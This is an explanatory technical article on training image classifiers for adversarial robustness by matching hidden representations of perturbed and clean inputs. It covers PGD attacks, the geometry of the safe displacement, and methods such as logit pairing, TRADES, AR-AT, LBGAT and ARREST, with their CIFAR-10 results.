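# Training for robustness by matching the hidden representations of adversarial and clean inputs

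## Why small perturbations move hidden representations, and what matching them could guarantee

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled pictures sets the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called weights. These networks do well on ordinary photographs, but for almost any picture that an ordinarily trained network labels correctly, there is an altered version that looks identical to people and that the network mislabels. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits two research groups with independently finding an effective way to construct such pictures in 2013. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example or a perturbed input, and the original its clean counterpart.

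One family of defences adds a training penalty, called an alignment loss, on the distance between the network's hidden representations of perturbed inputs and those of clean images. This is meant to make the network treat the two alike. Both the argument for this loss and the main reason to distrust it can be explained in a few lines of geometry.

### An encoder and a linear layer

A neural network receives a picture as a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple fixed function to the results, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The vector of numbers that a hidden layer outputs is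 the picture's representation at that layer.

The representation that matters most here is the last one before the labels. *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervision* (2021) splits the network at such a point into an encoder $f$, which turns the picture $x$ into the representation $z = f(x)$, and a classifier that works from $z$ alone. In most networks this second part is very plain. For each class $k$ it has a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$, and it computes a score

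$$s_k = w_k^\top z + b_k.$$

These scores are the logits, and the network predicts the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities but keeps their order. In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) apply their training penalty to this last hidden layer, partly because so little computation follows it that a small change in $z$ can change the output only by a limited amount. The behavior that is hard to predict occurs earlier, in $f$.

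### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an input that is close to a natural one and that the network labels wrongly. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for one the attacker has chosen.

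A numerical limit on the perturbation defines "close". Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the usual limit for CIFAR-10 lets all 3,072 values in an image change at once, each by at most 8. Many papers, including Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, which makes the limit 8/255, about 3 per cent of the range. In symbols, the perturbation $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where the subscript means that only the largest single change counts. Another common limit caps the perturbation's ordinary straight-line length, $\|\delta\|_2$, at 0.5. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has length $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, which is consistent with the remark by Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, that the 0.5 limit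 is the weaker threat.

These limits are conventions, chosen because they are easy to compute with and keep the change hard to see. NIST also describes attackers who put black and white stickers on road signs. Such stickers change a few pixels by a large amount, so a network that is robust to every change within the 8/255 limit may still misclassify the signs.

A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the training data and the details of any defence. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the network's outputs, and gray-box attackers fall somewhere between. Black-box attacks can also succeed. NIST lists methods that estimate a useful direction of change from the network's scores, methods that use only the final labels (the more query-efficient ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries), and transfer attacks, which build the perturbation on a substitute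 network and then apply it to the target. Researchers still prefer to test defences against white-box attackers because they want to know the worst case.

### Projected gradient descent

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights tells us how fast the loss would rise or fall as each weight changes. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the picture to change the pixels in a direction that increases the loss.

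The crudest attack does this once. It adds or subtracts the full 8 from every colour value, according to the sign of that value's gradient. This is the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence, takes smaller steps and looks again after each one:

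1. Start from a random point within the size limit around the clean picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has overshot the limit to the edge of the limit.
5. Go back to the second step, a set number of times.

With $\alpha$ for the step size, $\theta$ for the weights, $y$ for the correct label and $\Pi$ for the return to the allowed region around $x$, one round is

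$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Take a single colour value that is 100 in the clean picture, so that anything from 92 to 108 is allowed. Say the random start puts it at 105 and the step is 2. If the gradient keeps pointing up, the value goes to 107, then to 109, and the projection sets it back to 108. (The method climbs, despite its name; it descends on the negative of the loss.)

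### Why the representation moves so far

A 3 per cent change to a picture can move a hidden representation a long way partly because many small effects add up. Imagine a unit that sums all 3,072 values of a picture with weights of size 0.05, some positive and some negative. Random changes of 8/255 mostly cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about 0.09. If each change takes the sign of its weight, nothing cancels and the sum shifts by 4.8, about 55 times as much. Real units are more complicated, but this example helps explain an observation by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) in *Lipschitz Thinking* that harmful perturbations are easy to compute yet rarely occur by chance.

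Depth adds to the effect of a small perturbation. The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. According to *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020), layers in practice have constants above 1, so a small change to the picture can become a very large change in the last representations. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) measured this growth across 12 combinations of dataset and network, comparing each clean picture layer by layer with a harmlessly transformed version and an attacked version. At least one layer amplified the difference beyond the harmless range in about 88 per cent of the attacked pairs, against 4 per cent of the harmless ones. On average, the single largest jump accounted for 70 per cent of the total amplification. An alignment loss at the last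 hidden layer therefore acts on a difference that may have grown mostly at one earlier layer.

Salvatore and colleagues studied the same fragility in the input space. They took a standard network with 94.78 per cent accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and zero under attack, and measured the size of the region of picture space that it confidently assigns to a given class. By one measure, that region extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas natural pictures of a class occupy 10 to 20. A region that spreads through nearly all of the space passes close to every point in it, so any picture of a dog is close to one that the network confidently labels a truck. Even the most robust networks they tested had regions of about 250 dimensions. The correlation they found across 18 networks and their derivation for an idealised shape support the geometric account well, but don't prove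 that the dimension causes the fragility.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train on the attacks. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labelled pictures. The inner maximum finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, PGD perturbs each batch of pictures against the current network, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the perturbed pictures. For CIFAR-10, PGD took 7 steps of size 2 with a perturbation limit of 8.

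Adversarial training makes a network more robust but lowers its clean accuracy, the share of unattacked test pictures it labels correctly. The network architecture that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2 per cent clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3 per cent with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network was still 45.8 per cent accurate under a 20-step PGD attack. An undefended network that Mao and colleagues tested fell from 95 per cent to zero under PGD.

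Networks have become more robust since then, but slowly. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a network still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried. The public ranking RobustBench measures it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Across the 98 networks listed there for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bunzel found an average clean accuracy of 87.49 per cent and an average robust accuracy of 53.44 per cent. The most robust network reaches 93.6 and 75.28 per cent, so an attacker can still make it mislabel about one in five of the pictures it gets right. On average, the 98 networks' clean accuracy is 7.6 points lower than that of ordinarily trained networks with the same or a similar architecture.

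The min-max objective depends only on the loss, which is computed from the network's output. It doesn't restrict how a perturbation changes the hidden representation, as long as the predicted label is correct.

### How far the representation can move safely

Suppose a clean picture has the representation $z$ and the network labels it correctly as $y$. The lead of $y$ over a rival class $k$ is the logit gap

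$$g_k = s_y - s_k = (w_y - w_k)^\top z + b_y - b_k.$$

A perturbation moves the representation from $z$ to $z + \Delta$. The new gap is $g_k + (w_y - w_k)^\top \Delta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the added term can lower the gap by at most $\|w_y - w_k\|\,\|\Delta\|$, and it does so only when $\Delta$ points exactly against the difference of the two weight vectors. The rival therefore cannot overtake as long as

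$$\|\Delta\| < \frac{g_k}{\|w_y - w_k\|}.$$

If this holds for every rival $k$, the label cannot change. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives the same quotient for the distance from an input to the nearest boundary of a linear classifier. This result applies here because the last layer is a linear classifier whose input is $z$.

Suppose the predicted class outscores a rival by 4, and the difference between their weight vectors has norm 2. Dividing the gap by the norm gives 2, so the representation can move any distance less than 2, in any direction, without the label changing to that rival. If a second rival trails by 6 but its weight difference has norm 6, its quotient is 1, so a smaller movement can change the label to this rival even though its score is lower. The smallest quotient over all rivals therefore sets the limit. Moving further than this does not necessarily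 cause an error, because movement perpendicular to the weight differences leaves the gaps unchanged.

The argument for matching representations is that if the perturbed input's representation stays within the safe displacement of its clean counterpart's, the linear layer gives both the same label. *CANDOR* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, states the inequality the other way round: a classifying layer with Lipschitz constant $L$ can put two inputs on opposite sides of its threshold, each by a margin $m$, only if their representations are at least $2m/L$ apart.

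Displacement alone is a poor measure of success because robustness depends on its size relative to the gap. If every representation is halved while the last layer's weights stay the same, the displacement halves, but so does the gap (ignoring offsets). An alignment loss would fall substantially even though the network had become no more robust.

### Every perturbation, or only those the attack finds

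Write $r(x)$ for the safe displacement of a picture. The guarantee requires

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| < r(x),$$

a statement about every allowed perturbation. Training never evaluates that maximum. It runs an attack, gets one perturbation, and shrinks the distance for that one. If the safe displacement is 2 and the training attack finds a movement of 1.5, all looks well, and some other perturbation within the same limit may move the representation by 2.6. Brau and colleagues make the corresponding point about adversarial training in general: because the inner maximum is only approximate, training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and no guarantee follows.

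The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has 56.1 per cent accuracy under the one-step attack, 50.0 under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8 under 20, because the stronger attacks find more adversarial examples for the same network. When they trained networks on the one-step attack with large size limits, the networks adapted to that attack's narrow range of perturbations and showed no robustness to PGD. Tramèr and colleagues drew the same lesson from defences that added another idea to adversarial training and were less robust than adversarial training alone. They concluded that a model trained on an attack that often fails to find adversarial examples will not resist one that finds more. Because a stronger attack might also find more adversarial examples than the one used for testing, a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, as Salvatore and colleagues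 point out.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though they granted that isolated, worse perturbations could exist. But their evidence concerns the classification loss. The perturbation that raises this loss most need not be the one that moves the representation furthest, and an extra training term can change the loss surface that the attack searches. It can even make the gradients unreliable, so that the attack fails although harmful perturbations remain (gradient masking). Evaluators therefore build adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence.

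A proof could close the gap in principle. If the encoder were certain never to stretch a distance by more than a factor of 1.15, a perturbation of length at most 1.74 could not move the representation by more than 2, and the picture in the example would be safe from every change of 8/255. Brau and colleagues describe networks whose layers have such limits built in. An ordinarily trained convolutional network also has a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its value, and the easily computed estimate, the product of the layers' constants, is usually far too large to be useful. Complete verification of a single picture is NP-complete for common networks, so the computation required can become impractical as they grow. An alignment loss provides neither a Lipschitz bound nor verification. It is an empirical defence whose value depends on the attacks used in training and testing.

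### Two targets

The derivation measures displacement from the clean counterpart, and the most direct alignment loss does the same, penalising $\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|$. That target is specific to each picture and needs no label, but if the network misclassifies the clean picture, a perfect match reproduces the error. The alternative is a target for the whole class. Mao and colleagues found that attacks shift representations towards the false class, so they pull perturbed inputs towards other clean pictures of the true class. Other methods use a prototype, which is a single point representing the class, or a reference distribution, given by the mean and covariance of a group of clean representations. Distance from a reference distribution is usually Mahalanobis distance, which is measured relative to the group's spread in each direction: a shift of 2 counts as half a unit where the group typically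 varies by 4, and as four units where it varies by 0.5. The safety argument still applies if the logit gaps are those at the class mean, since any perturbed input within the safe displacement of the mean gets the right label, wherever its clean counterpart lies. However, the safe displacement is an ordinary distance, and a shift in a direction of wide spread can exceed it even when the Mahalanobis distance is small. The clean representations of the class must also fit inside the safe region, which is difficult when one label covers both a greyhound on a beach and a terrier's face.

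## Pulling a perturbed input towards its own clean version

A pairwise loss penalises the difference between what a network computes for a perturbed image and for its clean version. Researchers have tried losses that differ in which layer they compare, how they measure the difference, and whether they also pull the clean representation towards the perturbed one. This last choice has a considerable effect on accuracy.

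### Logit pairing

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network that a perturbed photograph of a cat is a cat. Nothing in its loss links that photograph to the particular cat picture it came from. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, supplied the link by penalising the distance between the two vectors of logits. For a batch of $m$ pictures, their objective is

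$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|s(x_i)-s(x_i+\delta_i)\|_2^2 .$$

Here $J$ is the classification loss on the clean and perturbed versions together, $s(x)$ is the vector of logits, $\delta_i$ is the perturbation that PGD found, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pairing.

An alternative is to compare the output probabilities, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they separate. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Kannan and colleagues consistently got better results from the distance between logits. They suggest two possible reasons. The gradient of the KL divergence can become very small, which slows learning. Also, adding the same constant to all of one input's logits changes the logit distance but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the KL divergence, unchanged.

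Under PGD attacks, pairing raised accuracy from 93.2 to 96.4 per cent on MNIST and from 44.4 to 46.9 per cent on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The largest gain was on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, where accuracy under targeted attacks rose from 3.9 to 27.9 per cent. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) soon reduced that figure to 0.6 per cent in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*.

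One of the control experiments by Kannan and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the idea of matching. They dropped the perturbed images and paired random clean ones, usually from different classes. This network reached 39.1 per cent accuracy under PGD on SVHN, not far below the 44.4 per cent of adversarial training, even though making the logits of a 3 resemble those of a 7 should do nothing for robustness.

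Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, offer an explanation. An attack typically lowers the logit of the correct class and raises the others. The pairing term pushes the perturbed logits back, but the classification loss already does that, and its scale is usually about ten times larger. Pairing mostly adds an effect on the clean logits: it lowers the correct class's logit and raises the others, which brings them all closer together. As with distances between hidden representations, a network can reduce the penalty simply by making every value smaller.

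In Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 experiments, pairing cut the variance of the logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02. Penalizing the size of the logits, without pairing, produced slightly more than half of the improvement in robustness. So trained networks do reduce the pairing loss by shrinking all their logits at once. Summers and Dinneen measured robustness with a 10-step PGD attack, and some of the improvement may come from making the gradients less useful to a short attack.

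### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, arrived at a similar penalty by way of an accounting identity. Call a picture a robust error if some allowed perturbation, including none, makes the network mislabel it. Then

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}},$$

where the natural error is the share of pictures that the network mislabels without an attack, and the boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that lie within the size limit of a point where the label changes. Reducing the boundary error doesn't require the correct label. It only requires the output to stay the same as the picture changes. Their method, TRADES, therefore uses the label for the clean picture alone:

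$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

with $p$ for the output probabilities. (Zhang and colleagues write the weight on the second term as $1/\lambda$.) Because that term needs no label, it can also use unlabelled pictures.

In logit pairing, PGD searches for the perturbation that raises the classification loss, and the penalty then applies to the resulting logits. In TRADES, the attack searches for the perturbation that maximises the divergence being penalised. This search has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the clean image the divergence and its gradient are both zero.

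Raising the weight $\lambda$ increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, and the gain per point lost shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, a weight of 0.1 gave 91.31 per cent clean accuracy and 26.53 per cent robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Raising the weight to 1 lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy and gained 18 points of robust accuracy. Raising it to 5 lost another 5.3 points and gained only 6, leaving clean accuracy at 81.72 per cent and robust accuracy at 50.64 per cent.

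Some of this trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness may be unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues construct a toy problem in which the input is a number between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates in stretches exactly as long as the largest change the attacker can make. The classifier that is always right on clean inputs is wrong on every input under attack, while one that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack. Photographs do not have this structure, though, and later work shows that part of the drop in accuracy from pairwise losses is recoverable.

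### From logits to hidden features

Kannan and colleagues ended their paper with the suggestion to pair intermediate features instead of logits. Write $x'$ for the perturbed picture $x+\delta$, and $z$ and $z'$ for the hidden representations of the two versions. The general pairwise loss is

$$\alpha\,L(\theta,x',y) + \beta\,L(\theta,x,y) + \gamma\,D(z,z'),$$

where $D$ is some distance and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. Many methods use the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors. Halving every representation leaves that angle as it was, so this choice of $D$ removes the incentive to shrink.

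There is a good argument for matching logits rather than hidden features. The last hidden layer of ResNet-18 outputs 512 numbers, which the linear layer turns into ten scores on CIFAR-10. A perturbation can therefore move the representation within a subspace of at least 502 dimensions without changing the scores. A feature loss penalises this harmless movement too, which may restrict the network for no benefit.

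The argument for matching features instead of output scores is that ten scores contain little information about an individual picture. A loss on a hidden layer gives a much more detailed target to the earlier layers, where much of the displacement can arise. *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2023) compared targets at different levels and found that representations gave a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than logits or attention maps.

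### What the plain loss does to the clean representation

In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) looked for problems with the general loss above, unmodified. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it gave up a little clean accuracy for some robustness, reaching 82.93 per cent on clean inputs and 46.50 per cent under AutoAttack, compared with 83.77 and 42.42 for their run of ordinary adversarial training. With WRN-34-10, a wider and deeper network, the loss reached only 41.17 per cent under AutoAttack, five points less than adversarial training without it.

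The plain loss failed even though it matched the representations closely. The average cosine similarity between clean and perturbed representations was 0.9985, where 1 means the same direction, and this was the highest of any method measured. But a projection of the representations onto a plane showed the classes less clearly separated. An encoder that gave every picture the same representation would match perfectly and be useless, and the plain loss seems to bring the network partway to that state.

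Waseda and colleagues trace the trouble to the symmetry of the distance. Let $\mathrm{sg}(\cdot)$, for stop-gradient, mean that training treats a quantity as a constant. Then the gradient of the distance is a sum of two pulls:

$$\nabla_\theta D(z,z') = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta D(\mathrm{sg}(z),z')}_{\text{moves the perturbed one}} + \underbrace{\nabla_\theta D(z,\mathrm{sg}(z'))}_{\text{moves the clean one}}.$$

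(They write the loss as the average of the two terms, which differs only by a constant factor.) The pull on $z'$ counteracts the attack, but the pull on $z$ moves a good representation towards one that the attack has damaged.

Suppose the correct class leads by 1 on the clean picture and trails by 3 on the perturbed one. If both representations move at the same rate, they meet where the correct class trails by 1, so they match perfectly but the model misclassifies both pictures. If only the perturbed representation moves, it ends where the correct class leads by 1, and the model classifies both pictures correctly.

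In a real network the two versions share their weights, so neither can move alone. A single linear layer, $z = Wx$, shows what happens instead. The attack displaces the representation by $e = W\delta$. With the squared distance and a step size of $\eta$, one training step on each pull changes the weights as follows:

$$\text{pull on } z':\; -2\eta\, e\,(x+\delta)^\top \qquad\quad \text{pull on } z:\; +2\eta\, e\,x^\top .$$

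Since $\delta$ is small next to $x$, the pull on $z'$ moves both representations by about $-2\eta\|x\|^2 e$, against the attack, and the pull on $z$ moves both by about $+2\eta\|x\|^2 e$, with it. When the loss contains both pulls, these large movements cancel, leaving the much smaller update $-2\eta\, e\,\delta^\top$, which shrinks the displacement. For a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image with every pixel value perturbed by 8/255, $\|x\|^2$ is about 250 times $\|\delta\|^2$.

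An attack pushes towards a wrong class, so in this simple case the pull on $z'$ should lower the classification loss, the pull on $z$ should raise it, and their sum should have little effect on it. Waseda and colleagues found this pattern in deep networks. Two losses are in gradient conflict, as they define it, when the dot product of their gradients is negative, so that a small step down one gradient raises the other loss. Under the plain loss, the cosine similarity between the matching gradient and the classification gradient hovered around zero, and more than 40 per cent of the parameters were in conflict, which larger batches did not improve.

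Two unrelated gradients would give much the same figures, so these alone are weak evidence that the objectives oppose each other. Testing the two pulls separately gives stronger evidence. Training with only the pull on $z$ produced strong conflict, while keeping only the pull on $z'$, as the stop-gradient does, raised the average similarity from 0.06 to 0.68.

### Separate normalisation and a predictor

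Removing the conflict with the stop-gradient alone lowered clean accuracy from 82.93 to 82.47 per cent and robust accuracy from 46.50 to 45.21. The stop-gradient blocks one of the two gradients that pull the clean and adversarial representations together, and Waseda and colleagues saw the distance between the representations grow. This worsened a second problem, in batch normalisation.

A batch normalisation layer subtracts the batch average from each hidden value, divides by the batch's spread, and applies a learned scale and offset. It also keeps running estimates of the average and spread for use after training. If a hidden unit averages 1.0 on clean pictures and 1.6 on perturbed ones, a batch with equal numbers of each averages 1.3, which is wrong for both. The more the hidden values differ between clean and perturbed pictures, the worse the estimates fit.

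The remedy is to keep two sets of normalisation layers and share all other weights. During training, clean images go through an auxiliary set and perturbed ones through the main set. After training, every input goes through the main set, so this method, unlike some earlier ones with split normalisation, doesn't require knowing whether an input is an attack.

| Loss (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Gradient similarity |
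|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.93 | 46.50 | 0.06 |
| Stop-gradient only | 82.47 | 45.21 | 0.68 |
| Split normalisation only | 84.35 | 47.96 | 0.14 |
| Both | 85.51 | 49.30 | 0.59 |

Split normalisation helps by itself, and the stop-gradient helps once the normalisation is separate. The paper's other three combinations of dataset and network suggest that most of the robustness gain comes from split normalisation, while the stop-gradient mainly protects clean accuracy. With WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, split normalisation alone raised robust accuracy from 41.17 to 47.31 per cent, and adding the stop-gradient raised it only to 47.98. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, adding the stop-gradient to split normalisation raised clean accuracy from 62.41 to 67.04 per cent and left robust accuracy about the same. Gradient similarity is a poor guide to either kind of accuracy, since the version with the highest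 similarity in the table has the worst scores.

The full method, Asymmetric Representation-regularized Adversarial Training (AR-AT), adds a predictor $h$, a small two-layer network trained to predict $z$ from $z'$. The distance term becomes $D(h(z'),\mathrm{sg}(z))$. Perturbed representations change from one round of training to the next because the attack depends on the current weights and a random start. The predictor can account for some of that variation, so the encoder doesn't have to. Adding the predictor raised clean accuracy from 85.51 to 87.23 per cent and left robust accuracy at 49.30 per cent. (A second ablation in the paper gives 86.29 for the clean figure.) AR-AT also matches several late layers at once and shifts weight towards the perturbed pictures as clean accuracy improves.

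Waseda and colleagues then applied the same repairs to TRADES, without the predictor but with a classification loss on the perturbed images. Clean accuracy rose from 81.25 to 85.62 per cent, while AutoAttack accuracy barely changed, from 48.54 to 48.58 per cent. So a good part of TRADES's loss in clean accuracy is unnecessary for robustness. The full AR-AT, which matches features rather than logits, reached 87.82 and 49.02 per cent on the same network. Its clean accuracy is about two points higher than that of the repaired TRADES, and the difference in robustness is negligible. However, the gain may not come from matching features alone, because AR-AT also uses the predictor and matches several layers.

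Waseda and colleagues took a trained AR-AT network and ran test images through the auxiliary normalisation layers instead of the main ones, keeping all other weights the same. Clean accuracy rose from 87.93 to 92.84 per cent, but accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 52.13 to 1.98 per cent. The target that AR-AT matches during training therefore comes from what is in effect a second network inside the first, one that is accurate on clean images but barely robust.

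### Targets from a separately trained network

Other methods use a second network openly. Let $t(x)$ be the target that it computes from the clean picture. If every allowed perturbation leaves the trained network's representation within a distance $r$ of $t(x)$, then so does the clean picture, which is the case $\delta = 0$, and by the triangle inequality

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\| \le \|f(x+\delta)-t(x)\| + \|t(x)-f(x)\| \le 2r .$$

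A separate target can thus support the same safety argument as the clean counterpart, though the displacement may be up to twice the matching distance. It also prevents all representations from becoming alike, because the targets differ between pictures and stay fixed during training.

In *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020) first train a network $N$ on clean pictures only, then train a robust network $R$ so that its logits on a perturbed picture resemble $N$'s logits on the clean version. They reason that a well-trained network's logits encode how the classes relate. Such a network may mistake a dog for a cat but rarely for a truck, whereas an attacker can cause an adversarially trained network to make either mistake.

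In their main method, LBGAT, the target isn't fixed. Both networks train together on

$$\|s_R(x+\delta)-s_N(x)\|_2^2 + \beta\,L_N(x,y),$$

where $L_N$ is the classification loss of $N$ on clean pictures. $R$ has no classification loss of its own and learns the labels entirely through the logits of $N$. The distance term also changes $N$, which drifts towards logits that $R$ can reproduce. This is the pull on the clean side again, but here it acts on a network that nobody will deploy, and the loss $L_N$ keeps that network accurate.

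On CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10, LBGAT reached 88.22 per cent accuracy on clean inputs and 57.55 per cent under 20-step PGD. TRADES reached 84.92 and 56.61 per cent, and adversarial training 86.82 and 52.87 per cent. Replacing LBGAT's squared distance with the KL divergence lowered its robust accuracy to 56.10 per cent, which agrees with Kannan and colleagues' preference for logits.

ARREST, the method of Suzuki and colleagues, keeps the target truly fixed and matches representations. It starts from a network with ordinary training, makes a frozen copy, and continues training the original on perturbed pictures with the loss

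$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y) + \lambda\,D\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_{\text{frozen}}(x)\big).$$

Suzuki and colleagues argue that clean and perturbed images follow different distributions, so a network trained only on perturbed images learns unsuitable representations of clean ones. Starting from an ordinary network helps at first, but its representations of clean images drift as training continues.

To limit the drift, ARREST compares $f_\theta(x)$ with $f_{\text{frozen}}(x)$ for each clean picture before attacking it. If the distance between them exceeds a threshold $\tau$, ARREST skips the attack for that step and adds random noise within the usual size limit instead. Raising $\tau$ means more pictures are attacked, which makes the network more robust but lowers its clean accuracy. Suzuki and colleagues also tried using clean pictures in place of the noisy ones, but this did not work well.

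Waseda and colleagues collected AutoAttack results for these methods on CIFAR-10. They ran every method themselves except ARREST, whose figures they copied from the original paper.

| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-34-10, clean | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.77 | 42.42 | 86.06 | 46.26 |
| TRADES | 81.25 | 48.54 | 84.33 | 51.75 |
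| LBGAT | 85.00 | 48.85 | 88.19 | 52.56 |
| ARREST | 86.63 | 46.14 | 90.24 | 50.20 |
| AR-AT | 87.82 | 49.02 | 90.89 | 50.77 |
| AR-AT with weight averaging | 86.44 | 50.28 | 90.06 | 54.03 |

On ResNet-18, AR-AT has the best clean accuracy and roughly ties with LBGAT on robustness. On WRN-34-10 without weight averaging, TRADES and LBGAT are both more robust than AR-AT. Waseda and colleagues rank the methods by the sum of clean and robust accuracy, which puts AR-AT ahead but gives the two equal weight. The last row also favours AR-AT, because averaging weights from many points in training often improves robustness and none of the competitors in this table used it. AR-AT's results when trained with a slightly larger perturbation limit of 9/255 are fairer evidence of progress. It then beat LBGAT on clean accuracy, by 89.83 per cent to 88.28, and narrowly on robustness, by 52.60 per cent to 52.49.

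The similarity between clean and perturbed representations doesn't closely follow these scores. On ResNet-18 it was 0.9693 for TRADES, 0.9450 for AR-AT, 0.9423 for plain adversarial training and 0.9236 for LBGAT. AR-AT made the representations barely more alike than adversarial training did, and LBGAT made them less alike, yet both were more robust by over six points. The plain loss had a similarity of 0.9985 but was less robust than AR-AT or LBGAT. Closeness in angle at the last hidden layer, which ignores the logit gaps, evidently doesn't explain why these methods work.

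Waseda and colleagues propose that LBGAT and ARREST succeed for the same reasons as AR-AT. Two networks already have separate normalisation layers, and with a frozen target no gradient reaches the clean side. They tested this by varying how many layers the clean and perturbed branches shared. The plain loss did badly when the branches shared all their weights and better when they were separate networks. AR-AT did best with everything shared, which also saves the memory of a second network. However, split normalisation requires batch normalisation, and transformers, the other main family of image classifiers, normally use a different kind.

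### A frozen diffusion model as the target

A frozen classifier is a questionable teacher because its own representations are fragile. It may recognise a bird by a fine texture that a perturbation of 8/255 can erase, and then no training can make the robust network recover the target from the perturbed image. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses a diffusion model instead. This kind of image generator is trained to remove random noise from images, so its hidden layers have to extract an image's content despite the noise.

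Such models already have a place in this field. The strongest recipes for adversarial training add millions of synthetic pictures that a diffusion model has generated. Huang and colleagues take the same model, freeze it, and add the term

$$-\lambda\,\cos\big(g(f_\theta(x+\delta)),\,h_{\text{diff}}(x_t,t,y)\big).$$

Here $x_t$ is the clean picture with a little noise, $h_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model's hidden representation of $x_t$, $t$ is the noise level, and $g$ is a small trainable network that translates between the two representation spaces. The diffusion model also receives the correct label $y$, so the target contains class information beyond what is visible in the picture.

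| CIFAR-10 setting | Without alignment (clean / AutoAttack) | With alignment (clean / AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic pictures, WRN-34-10 | 84.62 / 55.27 | 89.18 / 57.71 |
| 1 million, WRN-28-10 | 91.12 / 63.35 | 92.32 / 64.09 |
| 20 million, WRN-28-10 | 92.44 / 67.31 | 93.17 / 67.86 |
| 50 million, ViT-B/2 (a transformer) | 94.35 / 71.31 | 95.13 / 72.03 |

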